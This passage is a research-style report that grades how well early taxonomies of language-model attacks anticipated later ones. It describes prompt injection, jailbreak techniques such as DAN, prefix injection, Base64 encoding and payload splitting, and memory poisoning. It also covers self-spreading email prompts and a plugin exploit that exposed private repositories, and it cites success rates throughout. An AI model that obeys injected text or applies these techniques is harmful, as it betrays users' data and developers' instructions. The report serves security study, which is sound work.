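# How well early classifications of language model attacks anticipated later attacks

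## What it means for a classification to anticipate an attack

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one, from all the tokens before it. Since 2022 people have found many ways to use these models against their makers, their users and the companies that build products on them. In 2022 and 2023 researchers and standards bodies published the first classifications of such attacks. A classification, or taxonomy, sorts attacks into named categories by a principle such as the attacker's goal, the technique or the underlying cause.

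Attackers have since turned to images, very long prompts, stored memory and software that acts on its own. The early classifications and the later attacks both have dates, so one can check whether a reader of the classifications could have foreseen any of these developments. The check requires care, because almost any old category will seem to fit a new attack if it is read loosely enough.

### One stream of text

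Many of the attacks exploit the fact that a language model receives all its input as a single run of tokens. In an application, that input usually combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and material such as web pages, documents or emails. Developers mark the parts with tags, and training teaches the model to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat a web page as material rather than instructions, but nothing inside the model enforces that ranking. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model only predicts the next token, with no distinction between "data" and "instructions". In the post's example, a recruiter's tool asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, which the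 model may well do.

Older telephone networks had this problem too. The signals that controlled the switch travelled on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that the fix, from the 1980s, was a system called SS7, which carried the commands on a separate channel so that whistling no longer worked. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by passing the text in a form that the database engine can never interpret as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix.

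Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the boundary inside the models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role tags, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with one open model. The model's own reasoning scored 85% on the "reasoning" probe with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. The model represented the text according to its style, and the tags made almost no difference. Greater confusion also predicted more successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak secrets, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

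The same weakness can be measured from outside the model. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a model design that keeps instructions and data apart, uses a test with 9,160 pairs, each consisting of an instruction and a text to apply it to. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction or the text and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears alongside the original instruction and ignores it when it appears in the text.

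### Jailbreaks, injections and agents

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model obeys instead of the instructions from the application or its user. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and many attacks are both, but *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), usefully defines a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how the attack works. Someone who gets a translation tool to write computer code has injected a prompt, even if the code is harmless and no safety rule is broken. Persuading a model with no system prompt to give a forbidden answer is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no application instructions to override.

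Injection can be direct, where the attacker types the text, or indirect, where the attacker leaves it in material that the model will read later, as with the recruiter's CV. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. Until then, the usual picture was of a user misusing a model. With indirect injection, the user could be the victim, because a stranger could attack the user's assistant without direct access to it.

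The damage from an attack depends on what the assistant can do. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. According to David C, the worst case is whatever would happen if the attacker had those tools directly. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a collection of exploits against real products, describes a ChatGPT plugin that could manage code repositories. When a user opened a web page with planted text through ChatGPT, the text caused the plugin to make the user's private repositories public. OpenAI removed the plugin.

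### Sorting attacks and foreseeing them

Classifying known attacks is a different task from reasoning about possible ones. MITRE's ATT&CK, the best-known catalogue in computer security, records what attackers have done. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls it "retrospective and observational" and notes that a sister catalogue, ATLAS, extends ATT&CK's structure to AI.

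Threat modelers can start from a system's design, without any incident, and ask who could attack it, how, and why. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by a working group of fifteen practitioners, reduces the practice to four questions, the second of which is "What can go wrong?" In *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) describe modeling both the attack and the defense for particular data. They offer this approach to organizations that would otherwise rely solely on general "best practice".

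Rehberger describes a small case in which a developer anticipated an attack. An attacker might plant text that makes an assistant call a tool whose output contains the same text, so that the assistant keeps calling the tool indefinitely. When Rehberger tried this on ChatGPT, it stopped after ten calls because OpenAI had considered the threat and set a cap. Companies rarely publish their internal threat models, which limits how much outsiders can study this kind of foresight, whereas classifications are published and dated.

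That is one reason to read classifications as forecasts, even though their authors mostly built them to sort attacks. Another is that the authors often wanted them to cover future attacks too. Álvarez and Petrović (2002), in *Encoding a Taxonomy of Web Attacks with Different-Length Vectors*, wanted their scheme to cover known web attacks and some that might still appear. Greshake and colleagues organized theirs by threat instead of technique so that it could "generalize to future improvements in techniques and models". That is a claim about the future, and it is fair to check it.

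Defenders also have little choice but to use categories this way, because nobody can test every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible strings of just fifty tokens at around 10^250. A developer who works through a published list of categories is assuming that they represent attacks nobody has seen yet.

A classification can anticipate new attacks if the principle behind its categories is a good one. The periodic table is the usual example. Chemists arranged the known elements by their properties, found gaps, and correctly expected elements to fill them. In *A Vulnerability Taxonomy Methodology applied to Web Services*, Vanden Berghe and Riordan (2005) tried something similar at IBM for web services, which were then too new to have much of a history of break-ins. They described web services by their properties, looked up which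 weaknesses had gone with those properties in older systems, and inferred which would return. For instance, databases had a query language and suffered from SQL injection. Web services would use XPath, a query language for XML documents, so they reasoned that XPath injection was "very likely to be a problem". They state openly that their method assumes the new systems would bring variations on old weaknesses and nothing fundamentally new. That assumption is less obviously true of language models.

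### Seven classifications and nine families of attack

Seven classifications serve as forecasts. Five come from Perez and Ribeiro (2022), Greshake and colleagues (2023), Liu and colleagues (2023), Wei and colleagues (2023) and the HackAPrompt competition (2023). The other two are the 2023 Top 10 for language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and the 2023 draft of NIST AI 100-2, the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

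Against them stand nine families of attack that researchers documented later:

- **Images and sound:** the attacker puts an instruction, or a disturbance with the same effect, into a picture or a recording.
- **Computed strings:** a search program finds a string of tokens, often gibberish, that tips the model into complying.
- **Many-shot jailbreaks:** the attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.
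- **Gradual multi-turn attacks:** the attacker opens with harmless questions and works up to the forbidden one.
- **Memory poisoning:** the attacker plants text in an assistant's stored memory, where it affects later sessions.
- **Theft or code execution through tools:** planted text makes an agent send out private data or run the attacker's program.
- **Poisoned tool descriptions:** the attacker hides instructions in the text that explains a tool to the agent.
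- **Self-spreading prompts:** planted text makes a model copy that same text into messages that other models will read.
- **Forced overcomputation:** an input makes the model do far more computing than the task needs, which slows the service or runs up its bill.

The nine attack families overlap in practice. Poisoned memory can be the first step of a theft, and an image can carry almost any of the other attacks. This report uses nine families because that is a workable number to grade. Dividing them more finely would give somewhat different results.

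### The grades and the two shares

Each classification gets one of five grades for each family of attacks. The grades are this report's judgments, and readers may dispute them, so each grade should appear with the passage it is based on.

| Grade | What the authors had published | What that would look like for memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | A test in which the attack worked | Text planted in a trial assistant's memory takes effect in a later session |
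| Named | A description of the attack as possible | A warning that attackers could write to stored memory |
| Implied | A cause from which the attack follows | A statement that models may obey any text they take in, without a word on memory |
| Label only | A category that fits but is too broad to inform | A heading such as "loss of integrity" |
| Absent | Nothing that fits | No relevant passage |

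Grades depend on dates as much as on wording. The reference event for each family is the first public documentation of the attack working against a released model or product. A classification gets a grade on a family only if it came out before that event. If the classification itself contains that first documentation, it gets no grade on the family, because it reports the attack rather than anticipating it. A classification can still earn "demonstrated" for an early test on a mock-up built for the paper, provided nobody had yet documented the attack against a released model or product.

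Two shares then sum up each classification:

coverage = families graded "label only" or better ÷ all graded families

foresight = families graded "named" or "demonstrated" ÷ all graded families

Suppose a classification came out before eight of the nine reference events. It demonstrates one of the eight attacks, names two, implies one, has only a label for two and omits two. Its coverage is 6/8, or 75%, and its foresight is 3/8, or 37.5%. Foresight cannot exceed coverage. With so few families, changing a single grade can move a share by eleven percentage points or more, so small differences between classifications mean very little.

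"Implied" counts toward coverage but not foresight, because implications look much more obvious once somebody has drawn them. "Models may obey any text they take in" entails that they may obey text from memory, a picture or a tool description, but it entails so much that a developer in 2023 could not have known which of these to worry about first. This is the most debatable part of the method. One could argue that a statement of cause is the best kind of forecast and should count as foresight, since it reaches cases its authors never thought of, as the periodic table did. "Implied" is therefore worth looking at separately for classifications that sort by cause.

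### A scheme that covers everything

The two shares can be completely different, as they are for the oldest scheme in the field. Security engineers have long used it to sort harm into three categories: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with information) and availability (the system works when people need it). Rehberger could not determine where this triad comes from. It seems to have been first officially mentioned in the early 2000s, but the ideas are decades older, so it came before all nine families.

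All of these attacks fit under confidentiality, integrity or availability. Theft through tools is a loss of confidentiality, and code execution is at least a loss of integrity. Poisoned tool descriptions lead to one or the other. Instructions in images and self-spreading prompts both change what the system does, which is also a loss of integrity. Forced overcomputation is a loss of availability. Poisoned memory fits under any of the three. Rehberger describes one case in which planted memories sent all of a user's conversations to an attacker, and another in which they made ChatGPT refuse every further answer.

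*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) applies the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability to safety as well as security, and treats harmful answers as failures of integrity. On that reading, the triad covers jailbreaks, including computed strings, many-shot jailbreaks and gradual multi-turn attacks, even though the user is the attacker and no one's secrets or files need be at stake.

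So the triad's coverage is 9/9 and its foresight is 0/9. Someone who had only the three headings in 2022 would not have learned that an assistant's memory could be attacked, or that a long prompt could do what a short one could not. The headings would have fitted nine quite different families just as well. Vanden Berghe and Riordan make the same point about the catch-all category "other", which makes any taxonomy exhaustive but generally less useful. Their forecast about XPath injection was informative because it could have turned out wrong.

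Breadth is still useful for some purposes. A company that files incidents needs to put each one in a category, and the triad provides three good categories. Coverage measures breadth, and it is misleading only when someone cites it as evidence that a classification anticipated the attacks.

### What hindsight does to the grades

Matching later attacks too loosely to early categories is the most common way to find foresight where there was none. Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks into six classes by how the attacker builds the text, and they show how well newer attacks fit. Many-shot prompts go with faked conversation turns. Gradual attacks count as commitment, a persuasion technique, spread over several turns. Computed strings usually count as obfuscation, and readable text in an image counts as ordinary attack text delivered another way. These placements are sensible for sorting attacks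 in 2026, and Damianakis and Psounis call the coverage of their classes "a falsifiable hypothesis" and set out what evidence would make them add a seventh. But a 2023 author who had a category for faked turns did not thereby foresee many-shot jailbreaks, because a reader could not have learned from that category that the sheer number of turns could make an attack succeed. A better test is what a developer could have done with the old passage alone in the year it came out.

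Some apparent forecasts were reports of attacks that were already known. According to Rehberger, the security company Preamble privately told OpenAI about prompt injection in May 2022. Preamble made it public later that year, and the programmer Simon Willison named it in September. Perez and Ribeiro's paper followed in November. Jailbreaks were also circulating among ChatGPT's users soon after its release, as Greshake and colleagues noted at the time. Recording an attack that people already use is valuable, but it is not prediction. The reference-event rule is meant to separate the two, but it does so imperfectly because it relies on public documentation. If a few people traded an attack in a chat room for months before anyone wrote it up, a later classification will look more predictive than it was.

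Publishing a warning about an attack can also help cause it. Greshake and colleagues printed all their attack prompts in an appendix and put their demonstrations online to help other researchers. Damianakis and Psounis later merged twenty public datasets, including one from Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 work and one from Greshake and colleagues, into a corpus of 444,498 attack instructions. If a later attacker got the idea from a forecast, the forecast keeps its grade because it described the attack first. But it is weaker evidence that the researchers had worked out what attackers would do without the forecast.

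Neither share penalizes false alarms, because both count only attacks that arrived. An author who listed every imaginable attack would score a foresight of 1 without helping anyone decide what to fix first. (In statistical terms, foresight measures recall and ignores precision.) Greshake and colleagues come close to such a blanket forecast in one place, where they call it "conceivable" to map all known cybersecurity threats onto applications built on language models. A sentence that broad earns "label only" at most. That rule limits the credit for blanket forecasts, but it doesn't penalize a long list of specific warnings of which only a few come true. Dividing the warnings that came true by all the warnings an author gave would count the misses. But a warning from 2023 that had not come true by late 2026 may still do so, and some attacks may have failed to appear because somebody read the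 warning and fixed the weakness, as OpenAI did with its cap of ten calls.

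## 2022 and 2023: classifications of attacks typed by the user

Four of the seven classifications deal mainly with text that a user types into a chatbot or an application. One is based on what an attacker might want, another on a website where people swapped jailbreaks, a third on a prize contest, and the fourth on how companies train models to refuse. These starting points largely determine what a reader could have inferred about attacks that nobody had tried yet.

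### Two goals

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), the earliest of the four, came out on 17 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. It sorted attacks by the attacker's goal. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes an application print a chosen phrase instead of doing its intended task. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes the application reveal the developer's instructions, which may be a trade secret and may help the attacker plan a better attack.

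Perez and Ribeiro tested attacks on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. They took 35 sample application prompts from OpenAI's website and wrote a program that assembled attacks from interchangeable parts: an order to disregard the earlier instructions, a row of separator characters, and the phrase to print. They changed one part at a time to measure its effect. Against text-davinci-002, the most capable version they tested, hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time with ten separator characters and 43.6% with none. It succeeded 70% of the time when the phrase was harmless and 49.3% when the phrase called for killing all humans. Leaking succeeded less often, 2.9% of the time when they asked the model to print its instructions and 23.6% when they asked it to spell-check them.

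The four other versions of GPT-3 gave in to hijacking between 13.8% and 30.5% of the time, so the most capable model was also the easiest to hijack. A likely reason is that it was better at following instructions, including an attacker's. (The trend isn't smooth: the small text-babbage-001 did worse than the larger text-curie-001.)

The abstract's one warning about the future is that even unskilled attackers could exploit the randomness in GPT-3's answers, which would create "long-tail risks". This gives developers some information about who will attack, but it doesn't name a new method.

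Eleven months later, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still divided the aims of prompt injection into the same two goals, goal hijacking and prompt leaking. But goal hijacking is nearly as broad as the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It covers both an assistant that prints a silly phrase and one that forwards its user's mailbox to a stranger.

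### Ten patterns from one website

After ChatGPT came out, many attackers instead wanted answers that OpenAI had trained the model to refuse. They posted successful jailbreaks on sites such as Jailbreak Chat. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 of these prompts up to 27 April 2023 and published their classification that May in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. Three of them labeled the prompts independently, starting with eight patterns from an online guide. They then compared their results, merged some patterns, added others and relabeled all the prompts.

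The classification groups ten patterns into three types. Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the question, for instance by casting ChatGPT as a character or presenting the exchange as a research experiment. Attention shifting changes the task as well. The prompt asks the model to continue a story, translate a text or work out what a program would print, and the model gives the forbidden answer in doing so. Privilege escalation tries to switch off the restrictions, for instance by invoking a "sudo mode", named after the command that gives a user full control of a Unix computer. A prompt could belong to more than one type. Pretending appeared in 97% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6%.

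Liu and colleagues then combined every jailbreak with 40 forbidden questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited, and ran each combination five times on GPT-3.5 and five times on GPT-4. That made 31,200 queries. According to their tables, the jailbreaks succeeded 87.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. (Their text gives the higher figure for GPT-4, apparently by mistake.)

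Both figures overstate how often jailbreaks worked, because ChatGPT answered every question about two of the eight uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, without a jailbreak. Excluding those two, the rates calculated from the tables are 83% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for GPT-4. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer on the other six uses in only 8 of 150 attempts, so the jailbreaks made a large difference.

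The ranking of the patterns is less reliable. Simulated jailbreaking came first at 93.5%. Program execution came last at 69%, partly because ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the question inside it. But judging by the counts, each of these patterns was used in only two of the 78 prompts.

DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a role-play prompt that users rewrote each time OpenAI blocked it, keeping the same basic trick. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and version 9.0, written less than two weeks later, succeeded in all 200. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's efforts to block the older versions.

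They acknowledged that they had based the classification solely on existing prompts and that there were probably other ways to jailbreak ChatGPT "that are unknown to us". They called for a top-down taxonomy and suggested mapping the known kinds of malware onto jailbreaks, which might uncover new methods. They also noticed that ChatGPT occasionally answered a question it had first refused if the user kept asking it, and they suspected that its restrictions might be weaker in a continuous conversation. This comes close to predicting multi-turn attacks, although repeating a question is different from working up to it gradually.

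They were more hopeful about defense. They thought a company could eliminate jailbreaks by retraining its model to recognize the link between jailbreak prompts and prohibited answers, and that newer models would probably resist them better.

### Two causes

Two months later, in July 2023, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave something close to a top-down account, derived from the training process rather than from malware. Companies first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues proposed two ways this could go wrong.

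The first is competing objectives, in which the model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. In the "prefix injection" attack, the user makes a forbidden request and asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, willing opening. The model writes the opening because it is harmless, and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then very unlikely, because text that starts enthusiastically hardly ever turns into a refusal in the pretraining data, so the model goes on to answer.

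Prefix injection, which prescribes how the model's answer must begin, got GPT-4 to answer 22% of a set of harmful requests. The rate dropped to 6% when the prescribed opening was just "Hello!", so the content of the opening mattered. Another attack, which forbids the model to apologize or use the usual vocabulary of refusals, worked on 25% of the requests. It worked on none when the rules were reversed so that the model should consider apologizing.

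The other cause, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of material than safety training, so a model has abilities that it never learned to use safely. One example is reading Base64, a standard code that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models seem to learn it during pretraining, but safety training probably includes few or no harmful requests in Base64. As a result, GPT-4 can read such a request and may answer it. Wei and colleagues include many other tricks in this category, such as simple ciphers, translation, unusual output formats and hiding the request among several random ones.

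### What the tests showed about scale

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on 32 harmful requests. Sixteen were the examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the rest from Anthropic's safety tests, so the companies had already trained their models against requests like these. The researchers labeled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of requests for which each model produced a harmful answer.

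| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Whichever of 28 attacks worked on that request | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strongest single attack combined five techniques and succeeded on 94% of 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. To check that the attacks weren't just tuned to those requests, the paper tested the best three on 317 previously unexamined ones. The results held up, and the same combination succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

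These results help to explain why Liu and colleagues found GPT-4 safer than GPT-3.5. Nearly all of their 78 prompts relied on pretending, and role play worked less well on the newer model. Base64 encoding worked better on GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't understand the encoded request. A sample drawn from Jailbreak Chat in early 2023 would therefore make progress look steadier than it was.

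These results also suggest that retraining would not eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not remove either of the two causes they gave for successful attacks. One cause, competing objectives, comes from what the training rewards. The formula for training InstructGPT, on which they say GPT-4 is based, includes a term that penalizes the model for drifting from its pretrained version and another that rewards it for predicting ordinary text well. Such training trades safety against those aims by design, whatever the model's size. They suggested that a full solution might require including human values from the start of pretraining.

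Mismatched generalization could get worse with scale, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" came close to a dated prediction when it noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, but "GPT-5 might be able to do so", which would give attackers another route.

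From this they concluded that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simple filter that cannot decode Base64 will not detect a harmful request in Base64, and human reviewers may miss it too. The researchers expected an arms race in which models help to defeat their own safeguards. This had already happened on a small scale when they asked Claude to disguise a request in a form it could still read, and Claude came up with Base64 on its own.

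The classifications left several questions open, including whether attackers with access to a model's internals could find stronger jailbreaks, whether programs could discover jailbreaks automatically, and how well attacks over several rounds of conversation would work. Later attacks that used computed strings or built up gradually over several turns provided answers. The open questions were weaker than warnings of an attack, but a careful developer could have used them to decide what to test next.

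One of the 30 methods also looks important in hindsight. The attacker presents an invented dataset of harmful requests with answers, puts the real request last without an answer, and asks the model to continue. The attack succeeded on 53% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Wei and colleagues treated it as a mixture of prefix injection and an output-format trick. They tested only one version, so they did not measure the effect of a much longer dataset.

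### Borrowing from programs and from grammar

Other researchers in 2023 looked for categories in older fields. *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang and colleagues, February 2023) treats the model as a computer program. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) compares its attacks to return-oriented programming, in which an intruder strings together fragments of code already in a program's memory instead of bringing new code. The best-known example is payload splitting, in which the attacker cuts a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and asks the model to join them and respond to the result, so the input never contains the whole request for a filter to detect.

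According to the HackAPrompt paper, Kang and colleagues are also the source of "virtualization", in which the attacker slowly moves a model into a convenient context over several prompts. Virtualization dates from early 2023 and is quite close to a gradual multi-turn attack.

Rao and colleagues criticized existing classifications as often ad hoc and lacking a theoretical background. They drew on linguistics to sort techniques by the level of language that the attacker manipulates. Base64 is orthographic because it changes how the words are written. An unfinished sentence that leads the model to complete it is morpho-syntactic. Role play is pragmatic because it depends on context beyond the literal meaning. They classified the attacker's intent separately, as leaking information, producing forbidden content, or making the system worse at its job.

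They meant their scheme to cover "known (and possible)" jailbreaks. But like the triad, the levels of language can accommodate nearly any attack made of words, and they don't indicate which level will prove weak next.

### Twenty-nine techniques from a contest

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, late 2023) drew on far more data than the other classifications. It reports the results of HackAPrompt, a competition held in May and June 2023, in which more than 2,800 people from over fifty countries wrote over 600,000 prompts to make language models ignore their instructions. Contestants faced ten applications, such as a translator or a generator of movie titles, running on GPT-3, ChatGPT or the open model FlanT5-XXL. They had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a secret key. The organizers had used the best defenses they knew, but contestants broke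 nine of the ten applications within days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

Schulhoff and colleagues built the classification by gathering techniques from published papers, including all the work described above, merging duplicates and adding new techniques from the contest. They listed 29 techniques and drew a diagram showing which are kinds of others, as typos are a kind of obfuscation, and which are parts of others. Almost every successful attack combined more than one technique.

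Two of the 29 attacks are relevant to later attacks that used long prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues took one of them, the few-shot attack, from Rao and colleagues. The attacker adds a few invented pairs of inputs and outputs, and the model continues the pattern instead of following the developer's instruction. In their example, a tool that should translate into Spanish is given Spanish-to-English pairs and starts translating into English. They do not ask whether the attack would work better with more pairs, and the central fact about many-shot jailbreaks is that it does.

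Context overflow was new, and it used very long prompts, as many-shot jailbreaks later did, but to cut the model's answer short. ChatGPT tended to print the required phrase and then keep talking, which didn't count as a win. One team noticed that a model can handle only a limited number of tokens, shared between the prompt and the answer. They added thousands of tokens of filler, so that ChatGPT had room for about five tokens of output and had to stop after the phrase. The filler did nothing to persuade the model. A reader who knew both techniques had the two ingredients of a many-shot jailbreak, examples and length, but the paper doesn't combine them.

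The rules of the contest probably made that less likely. The organizers had noticed that successful prompts were often very long, and some people had proposed length limits as a defense, so the organizers deducted points for length to encourage short, robust attacks. Context overflow was still worthwhile because a win against ChatGPT counted double.

Other parts of "Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt" are more forward-looking. The paper lists six aims of attackers, including malicious actions, such as harmful calls to other software, and "token wasting", which runs up an application's bill by making the model write at great length. The contest didn't test token wasting. The paper also describes how an attacker can make one model write an instruction that a second model then obeys, which defeats the common defense of having a second model check the first. It mentions instructions hidden in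 images and sound, but cites researchers who had already used them. It also describes a "theoretical" attack using rare tokens that a model misreads, such as one that ChatGPT took for the word "distribute".

They were generally more pessimistic than Liu and colleagues. They concluded that defenses written into the prompt did not work and that the whole problem might be impossible to solve, because "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain."

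### What a list can predict and what a theory can

In 2026, Damianakis and Psounis counted Perez and Ribeiro's split and the HackAPrompt list among early schemes that "enumerate observed tricks or derive only a few categories" and predate agents. That is fair, but lists of tricks do help readers predict variations. Someone who read Liu and colleagues in May 2023 could expect more role play, in new forms and in combination with other patterns, and the history of DAN suggests that this was a reasonable expectation. Lists are also easy to use, because a tester can try every entry right away.

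The gaps in these classifications come from where the prompts were collected. Liu and colleagues used prompts from Jailbreak Chat, where people posted text for others to paste into ChatGPT, so they had no attacks that needed a web page, a stored memory or an email. Every prompt in the HackAPrompt contest was a direct injection. An attack's absence from either collection is therefore weak evidence that the researchers thought it unlikely.

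A theory of why attacks work can help anticipate attacks that are in no collection. The idea of mismatched generalization, for example, suggests checking whether safety training covered each new ability a model gains. In 2023, a developer could have checked this for images, much longer prompts, or languages with few speakers. Wei and colleagues also used their two causes to design new jailbreaks, which succeeded more often than the popular ones, at 94% against 75% on GPT-4 and 84% against 9% on Claude. This was a successful prediction, although they carried out the attacks themselves.

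The theory covers too many possible attacks. Schulhoff and colleagues thought that competing objectives "may be too broad to be useful", since almost any successful prompt injection could count as an example. Mismatched generalization has a similar problem, because outsiders cannot see what a company's safety training covered. They tend to infer a gap in the training from the fact that an attack worked, and then explain the attack by the gap. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly and called for open copies of safety-trained models. Their ablations help a good deal in testing the claim about competing objectives, but less in testing the claim about training data. On the five-step scale, a new kind of input that follows from the theory but that Wei and colleagues never mentioned counts only as "implied".

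Later researchers have nevertheless continued to use the two causes. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks on models that also take images, uses both to explain why such attacks succeed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually. Its hypothesis is that safety training did not cover the combination.

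In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) based their classification on the two causes and tried to define them more exactly. They picture the pretraining data as one large region containing two smaller regions from later training, one of helpful answers and one of harmful answers. Competing objectives are the overlap of the two smaller regions, where an answer is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization is the part of the large region that neither covers. They add a third cause, lack of robustness, for places where safety training covers harmful answers but with too few examples to withstand small disturbances, and a fourth category for attacks that mix causes. These additions suggest that two causes were not quite enough, although it must be hard in practice to tell no coverage from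 thin coverage.

All these causes explain why a model fails to refuse a harmful request, so refining them further would not account for attacks that make ordinary requests. An attacker using indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues had described five months before Wei and colleagues published, can ask for something as ordinary as forwarding a file, and safety training gives a model no reason to refuse that.

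## 2023: classifications of attacks on applications, and the official lists

Greshake and colleagues considered attacks by someone other than the person typing, which the chatbot studies had mostly ignored. By early 2023 Microsoft had connected a language model to its Bing search engine, and programmers were using open-source libraries to give models access to web pages, mailboxes and code. A stranger could attack a model through any of these sources of text.

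The first version of their paper came out in February 2023, and a heavily revised version followed in May. The dates matter for grading because by May they had tried several attacks on a real product that they could only describe or mock up in February.

### Ways in and kinds of harm

The classification covers both how the attacker's text reaches the model and what the attacker gains. It has four delivery methods. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves text where the application is likely to find it, such as a web page that a search will return. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, for instance by email to an assistant that reads the mailbox. User-driven delivery relies on tricking users into pasting in text themselves. Hidden delivery conceals the text, by encoding it or by bringing it in through several stages. (Hidden delivery isn't quite on a par with the others, because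 an attacker can hide text in a web page or an email equally well.)

The harms fall into six groups.

| Threat group | What the attacker wants | What Greshake and colleagues showed |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The user's personal data, passwords or conversations | Bing Chat coaxed a user's name out of them and put it in a link |
| Fraud | Money or login details | Bing Chat steered the user toward a scam |
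| Intrusion | Lasting control over the assistant | A mock assistant took orders from a remote server and reinfected itself from memory |
| Malware | Spread to other people and machines | A mock email assistant forwarded the attack to its user's contacts |
| Manipulated content | False or slanted answers | Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize |
| Availability | An assistant that is slow, useless or silent | Bing Chat timed out without answering |

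The classification sorts attacks by threat so that it would stay valid as models improved. This is a good argument, because a particular wording may stop working on the next model, but attackers will still want to use an assistant that can send email in someone else's name.

The drawback is that "fraud" and "availability" are nearly as broad as the old triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They describe what might happen after an attack succeeds, but they give a developer very little help in predicting which inputs will succeed. The six headings alone would therefore deserve little credit for foresight. Most of what the paper anticipated is in its demonstrations and its remarks about what would come next.

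### February: memory, email and remote control

For the February tests, Greshake and colleagues built their own assistant from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and LangChain, a common library for connecting models to tools. They had little access to real products and admitted they could not verify whether any were vulnerable.

In the memory test, the assistant had a simple store where it could save notes and look them up later. During the first session, it read planted text that made it save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to remember the last conversation. It then looked up its notes, read the saved part of the attack and came under the attacker's control again. The only visible effect was a pirate accent, a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker might want.

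They added that developers seemed likely to give real applications some form of lasting storage. The forecast therefore covered both where products were heading and how attackers would exploit it. A developer designing a memory feature in 2023 could have acted on both, for instance by asking users to approve each note before the assistant saved it. On the five-step scale, this passage supports a rating of "demonstrated" for memory poisoning, though the test was small and the reinfection happened only because the user asked about the earlier conversation.

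The email test used a mock assistant that could read, write and send emails and look through an address book. An incoming email contained instructions to write a new email with the same instructions and send it to every contact. The assistant wrote the email and sent it to all three people in its address book. If they had used similar assistants, the message could have spread from one to the next without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link.

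Greshake and colleagues compared this with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Their printed log covers only the first hop and doesn't show a second assistant receiving the message. The forwarded email also contained a placeholder where the text was supposed to repeat itself, so a later assistant would have had to work out what belonged there. But they did show a model copying an attack into a message that other models might read, which is the essential step. That supports the label "demonstrated" for self-spreading prompts too.

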